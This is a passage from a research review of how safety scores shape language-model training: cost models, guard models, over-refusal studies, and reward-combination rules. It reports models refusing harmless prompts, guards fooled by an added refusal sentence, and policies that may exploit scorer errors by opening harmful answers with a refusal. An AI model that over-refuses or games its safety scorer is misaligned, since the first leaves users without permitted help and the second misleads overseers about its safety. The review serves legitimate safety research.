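| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Rival | 898 | 842 | 93.8% |

The two cost models have almost the same precision (the share of passed answers that are safe), so they differ in how many safe answers they reject. At least 714 of the Safe RLHF policy's answers were safe, and the Safe RLHF cost model passed 86 of them. It therefore rejected at least 628 safe answers and passed at most 12 percent of all the safe ones.

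The precision figures are also less impressive than they seem. The published counts imply that 71 to 93 percent of the Safe RLHF policy's answers were safe, so passing answers at random would give a precision in that range. The rival let through 72 harmful answers from this policy and the Safe RLHF cost model let through 8, but a strict scorer makes fewer of these mistakes simply because it passes fewer answers.

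Pandit and colleagues found the same pattern on 1,000 labeled examples from the Safe RLHF project's test data. The Safe RLHF cost model flagged all 534 unsafe answers, but it also flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones. Their own cost model, which they retrained on the project's training data for this comparison, flagged 22 safe answers and missed 8 unsafe ones.

This second result gives the Safe RLHF cost model an accuracy of 58 percent. That is a reason to doubt the test's setup, because Dai and colleagues reported about 86 percent for their unified model on data from the same project. The results of Peng and colleagues conflict with the 1,000-answer test even more sharply. In their experiments, the Beaver cost model passed 91 percent of a published Safe RLHF model's answers, although GPT-4 rated only about half of that model's answers safe. Different prompts could explain some of the gap between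 9 percent and 91 percent, but probably not all of it.

A misplaced cut-off could explain much of the error. Pandit and colleagues report the Safe RLHF cost model's scores on a scale from 0 to 1, not on its original unbounded scale. If they applied the logistic function, the cut-off should be 0.5. They don't say how they converted the scores, which version of the cost model they used, or how they formatted the prompts and answers. The format matters because a model trained on conversations in one format can give shifted scores to the same text in another.

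Some of the printed scores fit this explanation. An answer about passing time at an airport scored 0.586 and one about forensic tests for poison scored 0.598, so raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.6 would classify both as safe. But no single cut-off would correct every error, because a refusal to help with a murder scored 0.985, higher than the 0.839 for an answer about smuggling information past surveillance that experts labeled unsafe.

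Counting how often a randomly chosen harmful answer scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one could separate the two explanations. Shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change this count, so a high count would suggest that the cut-off is wrong, and a low count would suggest a problem with the cost model itself.

The test data also favored the rival. Pandit and colleagues drew the 1,000 prompts from the same dataset as the rival's training examples, and their own team labeled that dataset under their strict rule about information that could assist misuse. They report 98 percent accuracy for the rival on a held-out set of only 48 answers.

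### What the XSTest scores measure

Pandit and colleagues also used XSTest, an outside benchmark with 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words and 200 harmful prompts. It was new to both cost models, which makes it a fairer choice than their own data. XSTest normally measures whether a language model refuses the right prompts, so the researchers adapted it to scorers with the formula

0.7 × (correct non-refusals / 250) + 0.3 × (correct refusals / 200)

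The larger weight makes mistakes on harmless prompts count for more.

| Judge | Safe RLHF answers: non-refusals, refusals | Score | Certifiable Safe RLHF answers: non-refusals, refusals | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF cost model | 18, 14 | 0.07 | 86, 51 | 0.32 |
| Rival cost model | 225, 187 | 0.91 | 241, 193 | 0.96 |
| Humans | 221, 179 | 0.89 | 225, 191 | 0.92 |

The counts seem to be the number of answers each judge rated appropriate. If so, the Safe RLHF cost model rejected nearly everything the Safe RLHF policy wrote, including most of its refusals of harmful requests. That would be consistent with the 1,000-answer test, but the same doubts about scale and format apply.

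The formula also appears to give higher scores for approving answers. A scorer that approved every answer would get a perfect 1.0. The rival scores higher than the humans on both sets of answers, which would be impossible if the score measured agreement with the humans. The result is therefore good evidence that the rival rarely flags acceptable answers to these prompts, but weak evidence that it understands the prompts.

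### Alarming words as a shortcut

Pandit and colleagues attribute the false alarms to words such as "dangerous" and "unethical", which can also appear in safe answers. A cost model could learn this shortcut from ordinary training because its loss falls whenever a score matches a label, whatever feature of the text produced the match. In a dataset of questions that people wrote to provoke bad answers, alarming words often accompany real harm, so a network can do fairly well by scoring the words. The data contains few harmless conversations about poison or hacking that would discourage this shortcut.

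The published scores suggest that words in the question can affect the cost score as much as words in the answer. Several plain refusals of violent or illegal requests scored between 0.79 and 0.99 under the Safe RLHF cost model, while the harmless answer about the airport scored 0.59. But the researchers selected these examples to illustrate the problem. A stronger test would replace one alarming word at a time without changing the meaning, and measure how much the score changes.

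The rival model's training data includes safe answers that contain alarming words, which should help break the link between words and labels. But the experiments don't isolate the effect of these answers, because the rival model also has a different starting network and loss.

### Refusal wording as a shortcut

A scorer can also make the opposite mistake and treat the wording of a refusal as proof that an answer is safe. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, tested this in guard models, which classify prompts and answers as harmful or harmless. They first examined two datasets used to train such models. WildGuardMix had 21,286 answers to harmful prompts, of which 10,651 were refusals, all labelled harmless. GR-Train had 19,750 refusals, only 114 of them labelled harmful. A guard trained on either dataset is therefore given almost no examples of answers that refuse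 and then do harm anyway.

The researchers then added a refusal sentence to harmful answers without changing the rest. They tried three such sentences and counted how often at least one changed a guard's verdict from harmful to harmless. For comparison, they repeated the test with three sentences that contained no refusal.

| Guard model | Training data | Failures with a refusal sentence | Failures with other sentences |
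|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7 billion parameters | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner, 1 billion | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner, 8 billion | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2, 8 billion | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning, 4 billion | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The percentages are shares of all harmful answers in the test. WildGuard detected only 67 percent of these answers without an added sentence, so adding one sentence more than halved its correct detections. Fuller refusals had a stronger effect than fragments, and sentences added in the middle or at the end of an answer also worked. Smaller guards were generally more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family.

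The two guards trained on Aegis2 data were much more robust. That dataset includes 5,200 added safe answers that respond to harmful prompts in varied ways, such as explaining a danger or offering alternative help. These answers broke the close link between safety and standard refusal phrases. The comparison doesn't prove that the data made the guards more robust, since they also differ in other ways.

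Feng and colleagues repaired guards that already had the shortcut without changing their remaining parameters. They searched for the attention heads and neurons that support the shortcut and switched them off, which affected between 0.7 and 8.6 percent of these components. The average failure rate across seven guards fell from 16.39 to 3.44 percent, and the rate on BeaverTails fell from 17 to 4 percent. Ordinary detection of harm changed little, and the share of genuine refusals that the guards recognized fell from 98.9 to 96.9 percent.

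Feng and colleagues didn't test cost models, but the conditions for the shortcut exist for them too. Refusals in the Safe RLHF data nearly always deserve a safe label, and an early model like Alpaca-7B probably rarely begins an unsafe answer with a refusal. Beaver-v1's refusals that went on to give harmful information are also consistent with the shortcut, since a policy would learn to write them if opening with a refusal lowered its cost and then complying raised its reward. A small model could also produce such answers for other reasons, such as imitating a refusal without being able to sustain it.

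In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, by contrast, the Safe RLHF cost model gave plain refusals high costs. If that test was sound, this cost model doesn't score a response as safe just because it is worded as a refusal. The guard results are therefore a good reason to run the same experiment on cost models, but they don't show how often cost models fail.

The shortcut could do more damage in a cost model than in a guard, because a guard fails only if the added sentence changes its verdict, while any change in the cost score affects training. If a refusal sentence lowers the cost of a harmful answer from 4 to 2, the answer still counts as unsafe. But with λ and β both at 1, the best policy writes it 7.4 times as often, relative to the other answers, as it would at a cost of 4.

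### How false alarms change the policy

A false alarm leads to over-refusal when it raises the cost of a useful answer more than the cost of a refusal. Suppose a user asks a harmless question that contains an alarming word. The useful answer has a reward of 2 and should have a cost of −2, while a refusal has a reward of −1 and a cost of −3. If the reference model writes both equally often and λ and β are 1, the best policy answers the question 88 percent of the time. If the word raises the useful answer's cost to 2, the best policy answers only 12 percent of the time.

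If the false alarm instead raises both costs by 4, it acts as an offset, and the policy still answers 88 percent of the time as long as λ stays at 1. But a moving penalty would raise λ, and at λ = 3 the policy would refuse half the time.

False alarms in the cost score can make a policy less safe on harmful requests. Suppose a crime plan has a reward of 3 and a cost of 4, and a refusal has a reward of −1 and a cost of −3. With a penalty weight of λ = 1, the best policy writes the plan 5 percent of the time. If the cost model reacts to alarming words in the refusal and raises its cost to 3, refusing lowers the cost by only 1, and the policy writes the plan 95 percent of the time. λ would then have to exceed 4 for refusal to become more likely than the plan.

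The trained policies' behavior fits this pattern better than it fits excessive caution. The Safe RLHF cost model rated only 7 percent of its policy's answers to the harmless XSTest prompts as acceptable, but humans judged 221 of the 250 answers, or 88 percent, to be appropriate, so at most 12 percent could have been unnecessary refusals. The policy trained with the rival did only slightly better, at 90 percent.

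The larger difference was on harmful requests. Pandit and colleagues trained policies with each cost model and tested them on JailbreakBench, an outside set of 200 prompts. With the moving penalty from Safe RLHF, replacing the Safe RLHF cost model with the rival raised the share of answers that humans judged safe from 57 to 71 percent, and the share judged both safe and helpful from 47 to 64.5 percent. This supports the claim that the rival gives a better training signal, but it doesn't show that false alarms caused the difference. The rival may also have had an advantage on this test because it was trained on prompts written in the style of JailbreakBench.

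### Over-refusal in recent models

A larger study, *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), measured both failures in 21 open models unrelated to Safe RLHF. It used four benchmarks, and two other language models judged the answers. The table shows results from OR-Bench, which contains many harmless prompts that look dangerous.

| Model | Refused harmless prompts | Gave unsafe answers to harmful prompts |
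|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, how often a model refused harmless prompts had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how often it complied with harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures, and Airavata-7B did badly on both. Some refusals seemed to depend on a single word or topic. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16 percent of the harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, and Llama-3-8B refused to respond when a user expressed pride in being Jewish.

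These results show that frequent refusal is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. But the 21 models differ in data, size and training, so the results don't show that a developer can strengthen the penalty on one model without causing more refusals. Most of the models are also small and from earlier generations. The refusal rates are more reliable than the rates of unsafe answers, because the two judges largely agreed about refusals but often disagreed about harm.

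Removing false alarms from the cost score may not be enough to end over-refusal. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) argue that over-refusal can arise even when every safety label is correct. They examined the gradients, the directions in which each training example changes a model's parameters. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful prompts paired with refusals all changed the parameters in similar directions. Those directions were closer to the change that would teach the model to refuse a harmless prompt that looks dangerous than to the change that would teach it to help with that prompt. Learning to refuse a request for a weapon can therefore make the model more likely to refuse a history question about weapons.

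Their method, GOAL, weakens this link during supervised fine-tuning. It finds the few directions that dominate the gradients from harmful prompts. When the model trains on a helpful answer to a harmless but dangerous-looking prompt with gradient g, the method replaces g with

g − Pg

where Pg is the part of g that lies along the dominant refusal directions. Learning to help then proceeds in directions that the refusal training mostly leaves alone. A second term in the loss pushes the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts apart.

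Chen and colleagues report relative gains of up to 14.03 percent in reducing over-refusal and up to 1.20 percent in safety over the next-best methods. The explanation is plausible for Safe RLHF, because its policy also uses the same parameters for both kinds of prompt. But the researchers studied models trained to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning with a cost penalty could produce different gradients.

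### Pushing a safety score too far

Over-refusal can also come from the way training uses a score. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), Kim and Kumar argue that models that write out their reasoning before answering often decide to refuse at once and use the reasoning only to justify the decision. To reduce over-refusal, they rewarded such a model for exploring harmful interpretations in its reasoning and, separately, for giving a safe final answer. An automated moderation service supplied both scores.

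Their first version added the two rewards and applied the total to the whole output. The safety of the final answers soon stopped improving, but the reasoning kept becoming more harmful, well past the point where it was useful. Capping the reward for harmful reasoning at a score of 0.3 didn't prevent this. The reasoning also became more harmful on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful.

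The version that worked applied each reward only to the part of the output it measured. Kim and Kumar report that the resulting model, SEAR-1.5B, had the best balance between safety and refusal among open models of its type and size, and performed about as well as a seven-billion-parameter model from an earlier method.

The moderation scores in this experiment may have been accurate throughout. Training went wrong because the reward affected text it wasn't meant to evaluate, so a better scorer alone would not have fixed the problem.

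### Using one cost model for training and grading

Developers who grade a policy with the cost model used to train it can't detect the errors that the policy has learned to exploit. In the constructed example with a missed harm, the cost model would classify 2 percent of the policy's answers as harmful at λ = 1, when the true rate is 53 percent. Further training could lower the measured rate to zero while the true rate stayed above 50 percent.

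One comparison in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* has this problem because Pandit and colleagues scored the answers with their own cost model. On 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, it classified 106 of their policy's answers as safe, compared with 22 for a Safe RLHF policy, a lead of 70 percentage points. When humans judged answers to JailbreakBench prompts, the lead was 34.5 points. The prompts were different, so the change of grader may not explain the whole drop, but the human result is the better estimate of the policy's advantage.

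Pandit and colleagues' comparison with SACPO, which trains directly on preference pairs, is cleaner because the learned scores and the human judgements cover the same 1,172 prompts. On a combined score for helpfulness and safety, their policy beat SACPO on 77 percent of prompts. Human evaluators preferred it 60 percent of the time for helpfulness and 52 percent for harmlessness, with ties counted as half. Most of the lead on the combined score came from the reward model, since the cost model classified almost the same number of answers from each policy as safe (919 and 922). Unlike SACPO, their policy was trained to maximize that reward model's score, so the problem of scoring a policy with the model used to train it affects learned rewards as much as learned costs.

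Training a separate grader solves only part of the problem. The unified cost model of Dai and colleagues was a new network, so it wouldn't necessarily repeat the accidental errors of the cost models used in training. But it learned from the same raters' labels, so if those raters overlooked a type of harm, the grader and the cost models used in training would both miss it. The earlier Anthropic test had the same limitation because it split one set of comparisons between two reward models.

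An outside classifier is more independent, but it can have weaknesses too. Pandit and colleagues checked their JailbreakBench results with WildGuard, the guard that Feng and colleagues found most vulnerable to refusal wording. For three of the four policies, the share of answers WildGuard rated safe was 3 or 4 percentage points lower than the share human raters did. For the policy with both the new cost model and the new penalty, WildGuard rated 93.5 percent of answers safe and human raters 91.5 percent. The difference is four answers, so it may be due to chance. The gap could grow if a policy learned to begin harmful answers with a refusal, because WildGuard would then rate as safe many answers that a person reading to the end would reject.

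## How developers combine helpfulness and harm scores

Safe RLHF lets developers set a limit on average cost, and the algorithm finds the penalty weight. Developers at DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Alibaba have published accounts of systems that also score helpfulness and harm separately, but combine the scores using a rule fixed before training begins. Depending on the rule, the harm score can act as a penalty, determine which score is used, or act as a multiplier that reduces the helpfulness score. Chittepu and colleagues describe several of these systems as combining two reward models "heuristically" and argue for an explicit limit instead.

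### One request under each rule

Rules for combining helpfulness and harm scores differ in whether a very helpful answer can make up for being harmful. In this constructed example, a user asks for help with a crime, and each answer has a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1. One rule, the switch, uses s when s is below 0.15 and h otherwise. Meta used this as part of its rule for Llama 2.

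| Rule | Detailed plan (h = 0.9, s = 0.1) | Vague plan (h = 0.8, s = 0.4) | Refusal with alternatives (h = 0.3, s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction, h − 0.5(1 − s) | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Subtraction, h − (1 − s) | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Switch | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Product, h × s | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

Subtraction lets helpfulness offset harm at a fixed rate, so both plans score higher than the refusal when the penalty weight is 0.5. A weight of 1 puts the refusal first, but only because the helpfulness score h can't exceed 1 here. Many reward models have no upper limit, and a detailed plan with a reward of 3 would still score higher than the refusal at that weight. In Safe RLHF, a high enough reward can also outweigh harm at any given weight.

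The switch excludes helpfulness from the score when safety is below 0.15, so the detailed plan can't outscore the vague one by becoming more useful. The vague plan is above that threshold, where harm is excluded instead, so it keeps its full helpfulness score.

Under the product, an answer can never score higher than its safety score, so this refusal outscores every answer with s below 0.3. The vague plan still scores slightly higher than the refusal, so helpfulness can make up for partial harm. The refusal also has to be somewhat helpful, because a bare refusal with a helpfulness of 0.05 would score below even the detailed plan.

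Multiplying the scores works only if both have a meaningful zero. Adding 1 to every helpfulness score would not change the ranking under subtraction, but under multiplication it would put the refusal (1.3) well ahead of the vague plan (0.72). Negative helpfulness scores are a worse problem because they would make training reward harm. An answer with a helpfulness of −2 scores −2 if its safety is 1, but −0.2 if its safety is 0.1. An ordinary reward model has no meaningful zero, so developers have to convert its output before they can multiply it.

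### Penalties in Sparrow and rule-based rewards

DeepMind used both a sum and a product to combine scores for Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese et al., 2022) describes two scorers trained from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. The preference model scores how much people like a response. The rule model reads a conversation together with one of 23 written rules, such as a ban on threatening statements, and estimates the probability that Sparrow broke that rule. To collect data for the rule model, raters tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule and then reported whether it had.

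During reinforcement learning, the researchers averaged the scores for following each rule and added the result to the preference score, along with rewards for valid and concise responses. Adding a score for following rules amounts to subtracting a penalty for breaking them. The preference and rule models' outputs have different ranges, so the researchers first rescaled each by subtracting its running mean and dividing by its running standard deviation.

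This rescaling changes the penalty weight, although no limit controls the weight. Breaking one rule out of 23 lowers the average rule score by about 0.04. If the standard deviation of that average is 0.1, the violation lowers the rescaled score by 0.4 points, but if it is 0.02, the drop is 2.2 points. As with separately scaled scores in GRPO, the penalty for each violation tends to grow as violations become rarer.

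When Sparrow answered a user, it generated eight responses and returned the one with the highest value of

σ(R − R_avg) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

where R is the response's preference score, R_avg is the average preference score, and pᵢ is the estimated probability that the response follows rule i. Because σ is always positive, negative preference scores cause no problem here.

Taking the nth root weakens the multiplier considerably. Suppose a response follows 22 rules perfectly but has only a 1 percent chance of having followed the 23rd. The multiplier is then 0.82. If the response's preference score is one point above average, its combined score is 0.60, which is higher than the 0.50 for a fully compliant response of average quality. Multiplication rules out a violating response completely only when the estimated chance of compliance is zero.

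Glaese and colleagues tested the rule scores by training some versions of the chatbot on preferences alone. Raters preferred these versions' responses more often than those of the original Chinchilla chatbot, but could also get these versions to break rules more often. Adding the rule scores lowered the violation rate, and so did adding attack prompts to the training data. Making both changes produced the fewest violations and kept most of the gain in preference.

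Violations fell for every rule except those on stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, microaggressions and insults. The researchers had collected less data on these rules out of concern for raters' well-being. They also suspected that many people who supplied the preference data had never worked with the rules and so sometimes chose responses that broke them. If so, the preference score rewarded some of the behavior that the rule score penalized.

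OpenAI's rule-based rewards use addition as well, but people write the rules in much more detail and a language model applies them. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, start with a reward model trained only on helpfulness. A second language model then checks each answer against simple statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticizes the user's values". The total reward is

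R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Each feature φ has a weight w, and most features are probabilities that a statement is true of the answer. There are 18 to 23 features, depending on whether the policy should comply, refuse briefly or refuse with more care, as it should when a user mentions self-harm. The harm score acts as a penalty or bonus that the written rules define.

To set the weights, the researchers generated several answers to each prompt, including an ideal refusal, flawed refusals and an answer with the forbidden content. They fitted the weights so that the total reward ranked these answers correctly. For example, if the helpfulness model gives the forbidden answer 5 points and the ideal refusal 1, the rules must favor the refusal by more than 4 points. The fitted weights may not correctly rank answers unlike the generated ones. If the policy later produces a harmful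 answer with a helpfulness score of 9, the same weights may be too small to rank the refusal above it.

Mu and colleagues used written rules because raters fill gaps in their instructions with their own preferences. In one of their experiments on self-harm, some raters favored answers that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not help people elsewhere. Correcting such a preference usually means relabeling data. Rules also let the researchers specify the style of a refusal. Applying the rules directly during reinforcement learning preserves detail that would be lost if a reward model learned from labels.

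The researchers used an F1 score, which here is the harmonic mean of safety and usefulness. Rule-based rewards scored 97.1, training with human safety data scored 91.7, and training on helpfulness alone scored 95.8. The human data did worse than no separate safety reward because it made the policy refuse too much. Rule-based rewards beat helpfulness alone by only 1.3 points. Different balances of safety and usefulness can also produce the same F1 score, since 97.1 could mean 97.1 percent on both measures or 100 percent on one and 94.4 percent on the other.

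### Switches in Llama 2 and Qwen3Guard

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety for Llama 2, an open language model. *Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023) argues that a single reward model would struggle to score both because it would have to tell adversarial prompts from ordinary ones as well as rank answers. Meta collected a separate set of comparisons for each model. In the safety comparisons, raters also recorded whether each answer was safe, and the researchers left out pairs in which a rater had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one.

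Meta's accuracy figures support using separate models more clearly for helpfulness than for safety. On Meta's helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model agreed with raters 63.2 percent of the time and the safety model 56.2 percent. On the safety comparisons, the safety model scored 64.5 percent and the helpfulness model 62.8 percent. This gap may be small because the helpfulness model's training data also included safety comparisons. The gap was larger on pairs where raters considered one answer significantly safer, with the safety model at 94.3 percent and the helpfulness model at 89.9 percent.

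During reinforcement learning, one of the two scores determines the reward:

- R_safety, if the prompt has a safety tag or R_safety is below 0.15
- R_helpful, otherwise

The researchers tagged prompts that might lead to unsafe answers. They then applied the inverse of the logistic function to the chosen score, rescaled the result to make training more stable, and subtracted a KL penalty.

For prompts with a safety tag, helpfulness has no effect on the reward, so useful detail cannot make up for harm. The model can always raise its score by giving a safer refusal, which brings back the pressure towards caution that a cost limit removes. However, Meta's safety guidelines also asked raters to favor answers that explain the risk and offer further information.

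If a prompt has no tag, an unsafe answer gets a penalty only if it scores below the threshold of 0.15. In Meta's safety test set, 89 percent of the answers that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55 percent of the unsafe answers scored that low. The test set came from people trying to provoke unsafe answers, so missed harms may be rarer on ordinary prompts.

The switch can also put a harmful answer above a safe one. Suppose a harmful answer to an untagged prompt has a safety score of 0.14, and a safe but useless answer has a helpfulness score of 0.05. The harmful answer gets the higher reward because the formula uses its safety score but uses the other answer's helpfulness score. Comparing the two would make sense only if any given score meant the same thing in both models.

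To measure the effect of safety data, Touvron and colleagues kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples and increased the number of safety examples from zero to about 100,000. Average safety scores rose, the worst answers gradually disappeared, and average helpfulness scores stayed level. The policy wrongly refused only about 0.05 percent of ordinary helpfulness prompts, but it refused a much larger share of harmless prompts that contained alarming words. Meta's own reward models produced the safety and helpfulness scores, so those results are less independent. The experiment also had no version without the switch between the two scores, so it can't show how much the switch contributed.

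Alibaba's Qwen team tested a different switch. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model that classifies text as safe, unsafe or controversial and also detects refusals. The team used the guard model to train Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model that can reason before answering or answer directly, and compared two rewards.

The guard-only reward is 1 if the guard classifies both the reasoning and the answer as safe, and 0 otherwise. The hybrid reward adds a helpfulness score H from a model called WorldPM:

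- min(−10, H), if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe
- min(−5, H), if the answer is a refusal
- H, otherwise

The caps prevent a high helpfulness score from raising an unsafe answer's score above −10. Unlike the Llama 2 rule, this rule keeps a detected harmful answer below a refusal unless the refusal's helpfulness score is −10 or lower. The researchers added H and the refusal penalty because they expected a policy trained only on safety to refuse everything.

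The guard-only policy came close to doing so. The table gives safety scores from WildGuard and from Qwen3-235B, a larger language model, and refusal rates from WildGuard. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of general requests. All figures are percentages.

| Mode and reward | Safe, Qwen3-235B | Safe, WildGuard | Refusals | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers, before training | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 | 9.5 |
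| Direct answers, guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 8.5 |
| Direct answers, hybrid | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 |
| Reasoning, before training | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 | 13.7 |
| Reasoning, guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 11.7 |
| Reasoning, hybrid | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 |

The test set contained 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. If the refusal rates cover all of them, the guard-only policy that answered directly must have refused at least 135 of the harmless prompts, because it answered only about 75 in total. The hybrid policy had a low refusal rate on mostly harmful prompts, so it usually responded in another way, such as by giving general information or a safer alternative.

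The measured safety of those answers depends on the judge. The researchers emphasize WildGuard's figures of over 97 percent, but Qwen3-235B rated between 13 and 17 percent of the hybrid policy's answers unsafe. The hybrid reward may have encouraged some of this risk. Suppose a safe and useful answer scores 2. A policy that attempts one but produces an unsafe answer a fraction p of the time averages 2 − 12p, while a refusal scores −5. Attempting an answer therefore earns a higher average reward than refusing unless more than 58 percent of attempts are unsafe. A milder penalty for refusing would lower that threshold.

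The guard-only reward is also a weak comparison for the hybrid, since both policies trained only on harmful prompts and the guard-only reward gave no credit for being helpful. Kim and Kumar avoided this problem in their reasoning experiment by using safety scores on harmful prompts and helpfulness scores on harmless ones, to keep the policy from learning to refuse everything. Training a guard-only policy on harmless prompts as well would show whether the hybrid's refusal penalty is necessary. The hybrid reward also lowered accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 55.9 to 51.2 percent with reasoning turned on.

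### The product in safe-completion training

OpenAI used a product for GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, the company developed rule-based rewards for GPT-4, and safe-completion training was the next step. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give the reward for a safety-related prompt as

r = h × s

where both scores run from 0 to 1. The safety score s measures how well the final answer follows a written policy for the relevant type of harm. It is 1 for full compliance, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and somewhere between for a minor or borderline one. The helpfulness score h is high if an answer does what the user asked or if it helps indirectly, for example by explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative.

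The researchers wanted to replace training that teaches a model either to comply or to refuse. In their example, two requests ask for the same technical details about igniting a firework charge from a distance. The earlier model o3 answered one fully and refused the other because its wording sounded more malicious. A reward based on the answer encourages the policy to respond according to what the information could do, however the user phrases the request. It also allows a partial answer, such as general safety guidance without the circuit values.

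OpenAI's post calls the safety part a "safety constraint", but the formula has no limit like the one in Safe RLHF. Taking logarithms turns it into a penalty:

log r = log h − (−log s)

The cost here is −log s, with a fixed weight of 1. It is zero for a fully safe answer and grows without bound as s approaches zero, so an answer with a severe violation gets no reward. A violation with s = 0.5 has a cost of 0.69, which an answer can offset by being twice as helpful as the alternative.

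Like RePO's rectified penalty, the product gives no credit for making an already safe answer safer, because the safety score stops at 1.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe completions. They also compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3, although those models differ in many other ways. Human reviewers judged answers to 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's policies.

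| Model | Rated safe | More helpful in direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled test, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled test, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

People who did not know which model wrote each answer found a large gain in helpfulness. The number of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled test and by half between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking.

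Automated grading of about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users gave similar results, except that in the controlled test, safe completions scored slightly worse on safety when answering malicious requests. The researchers think these extra failures were mostly minor. That is plausible when the two scores are multiplied, because a mildly unsafe answer still earns part of its reward.

In a controlled experiment on 620 prompts related to biological risks, the model trained with safe completions was about as safe as the model trained to refuse, and it scored half a point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale. Among GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers to these prompts, 14.7 percent could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's.

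These results support the training method as a whole, but they don't show how much multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores contributes. Safe-completion training also changes the supervised examples, which teach the model to choose between a direct answer, a limited answer and a refusal with alternatives. Training on the same examples with h − λ(1 − s) as the reward would test the effect of the formula separately. The automated helpfulness scale also favors methods that reward indirect help, because it gives a bare refusal the lowest grade and credits safety advice.

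The published method leaves out details that another developer would need, including a numerical scale for converting the severity of a violation into s and an explanation of how this reward fits with the rewards for ordinary tasks. For Anthropic, Yuan and colleagues cite the 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reports a preference in training for answers that both comply with policy and are more helpful. As they describe it, the card gives no explicit formula for combining the scores. The OpenAI and Qwen accounts date from 2025, and later models may use other rewards.

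### Explicit limits and written rules

The main argument for an explicit limit is that it lets developers choose how much harm to accept. When the scores are multiplied instead, the trade-off depends on how someone assigned the values between 0 and 1, and developers learn the resulting rate of harm only after training. If that rate is too high, they have to change the scale or the formula. For example, they could use h × s² as the reward, which lowers the vague plan's score in the earlier example from 0.32 to 0.13 and ranks the refusal first. The exponent then acts like a penalty weight, and adjusting it until measured harm met a target would amount to using a moving penalty.

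The strongest argument for written rules is that developers can see and revise the standard behind the harm score they are limiting, whereas a cost model can learn unintended preferences from raters' labels. Yuan and colleagues revised their policy on wrongdoing in this way. The earlier version required a refusal whenever a prompt seemed to ask for advice on committing a crime, while the new one is based on whether the answer would make harm materially easier. Making the same change to a cost model would probably require relabeling every affected answer.

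Written rules also reduce human labeling. Mu and colleagues labeled 518 answers by hand to tune their grader's instructions, and they report that Sparrow's human data comprised more than 14,000 conversations. But the grader has to be capable enough to judge answers accurately. The average accuracy of OpenAI's graders on individual statements rose from 44 percent for the smallest model tested to 94 percent for the largest.

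Developers could ask one judge to read the whole written policy and give each answer a single overall score. The judge could weigh a small risk against a large benefit in context, which a fixed formula can't do. But Mu and colleagues found that language models were more accurate on narrow questions than when they rated an answer against a long policy. A single score also doesn't show why an answer did badly, so a developer can't tell whether the model is becoming more harmful or less useful.

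Rules can also miss harms that developers did not foresee. Glaese and colleagues asked some raters to provoke harmful behavior without targeting a particular rule. At least 19 of the 566 resulting conversations contained a harm that none of the specific rules covered. A cost model trained on general judgements of harm might detect some of these harms if raters recognized them.

A developer can combine an explicit limit with a written policy, because the policy defines what the score measures and the limit constrains how training uses it. For example, the developer could grade answers against the policy, treat 1 − s as the cost, where s is the score, and require the average cost to stay below 0.01. Since this cost is never negative, at most 1 percent of answers could be severe violations if the grades were accurate.
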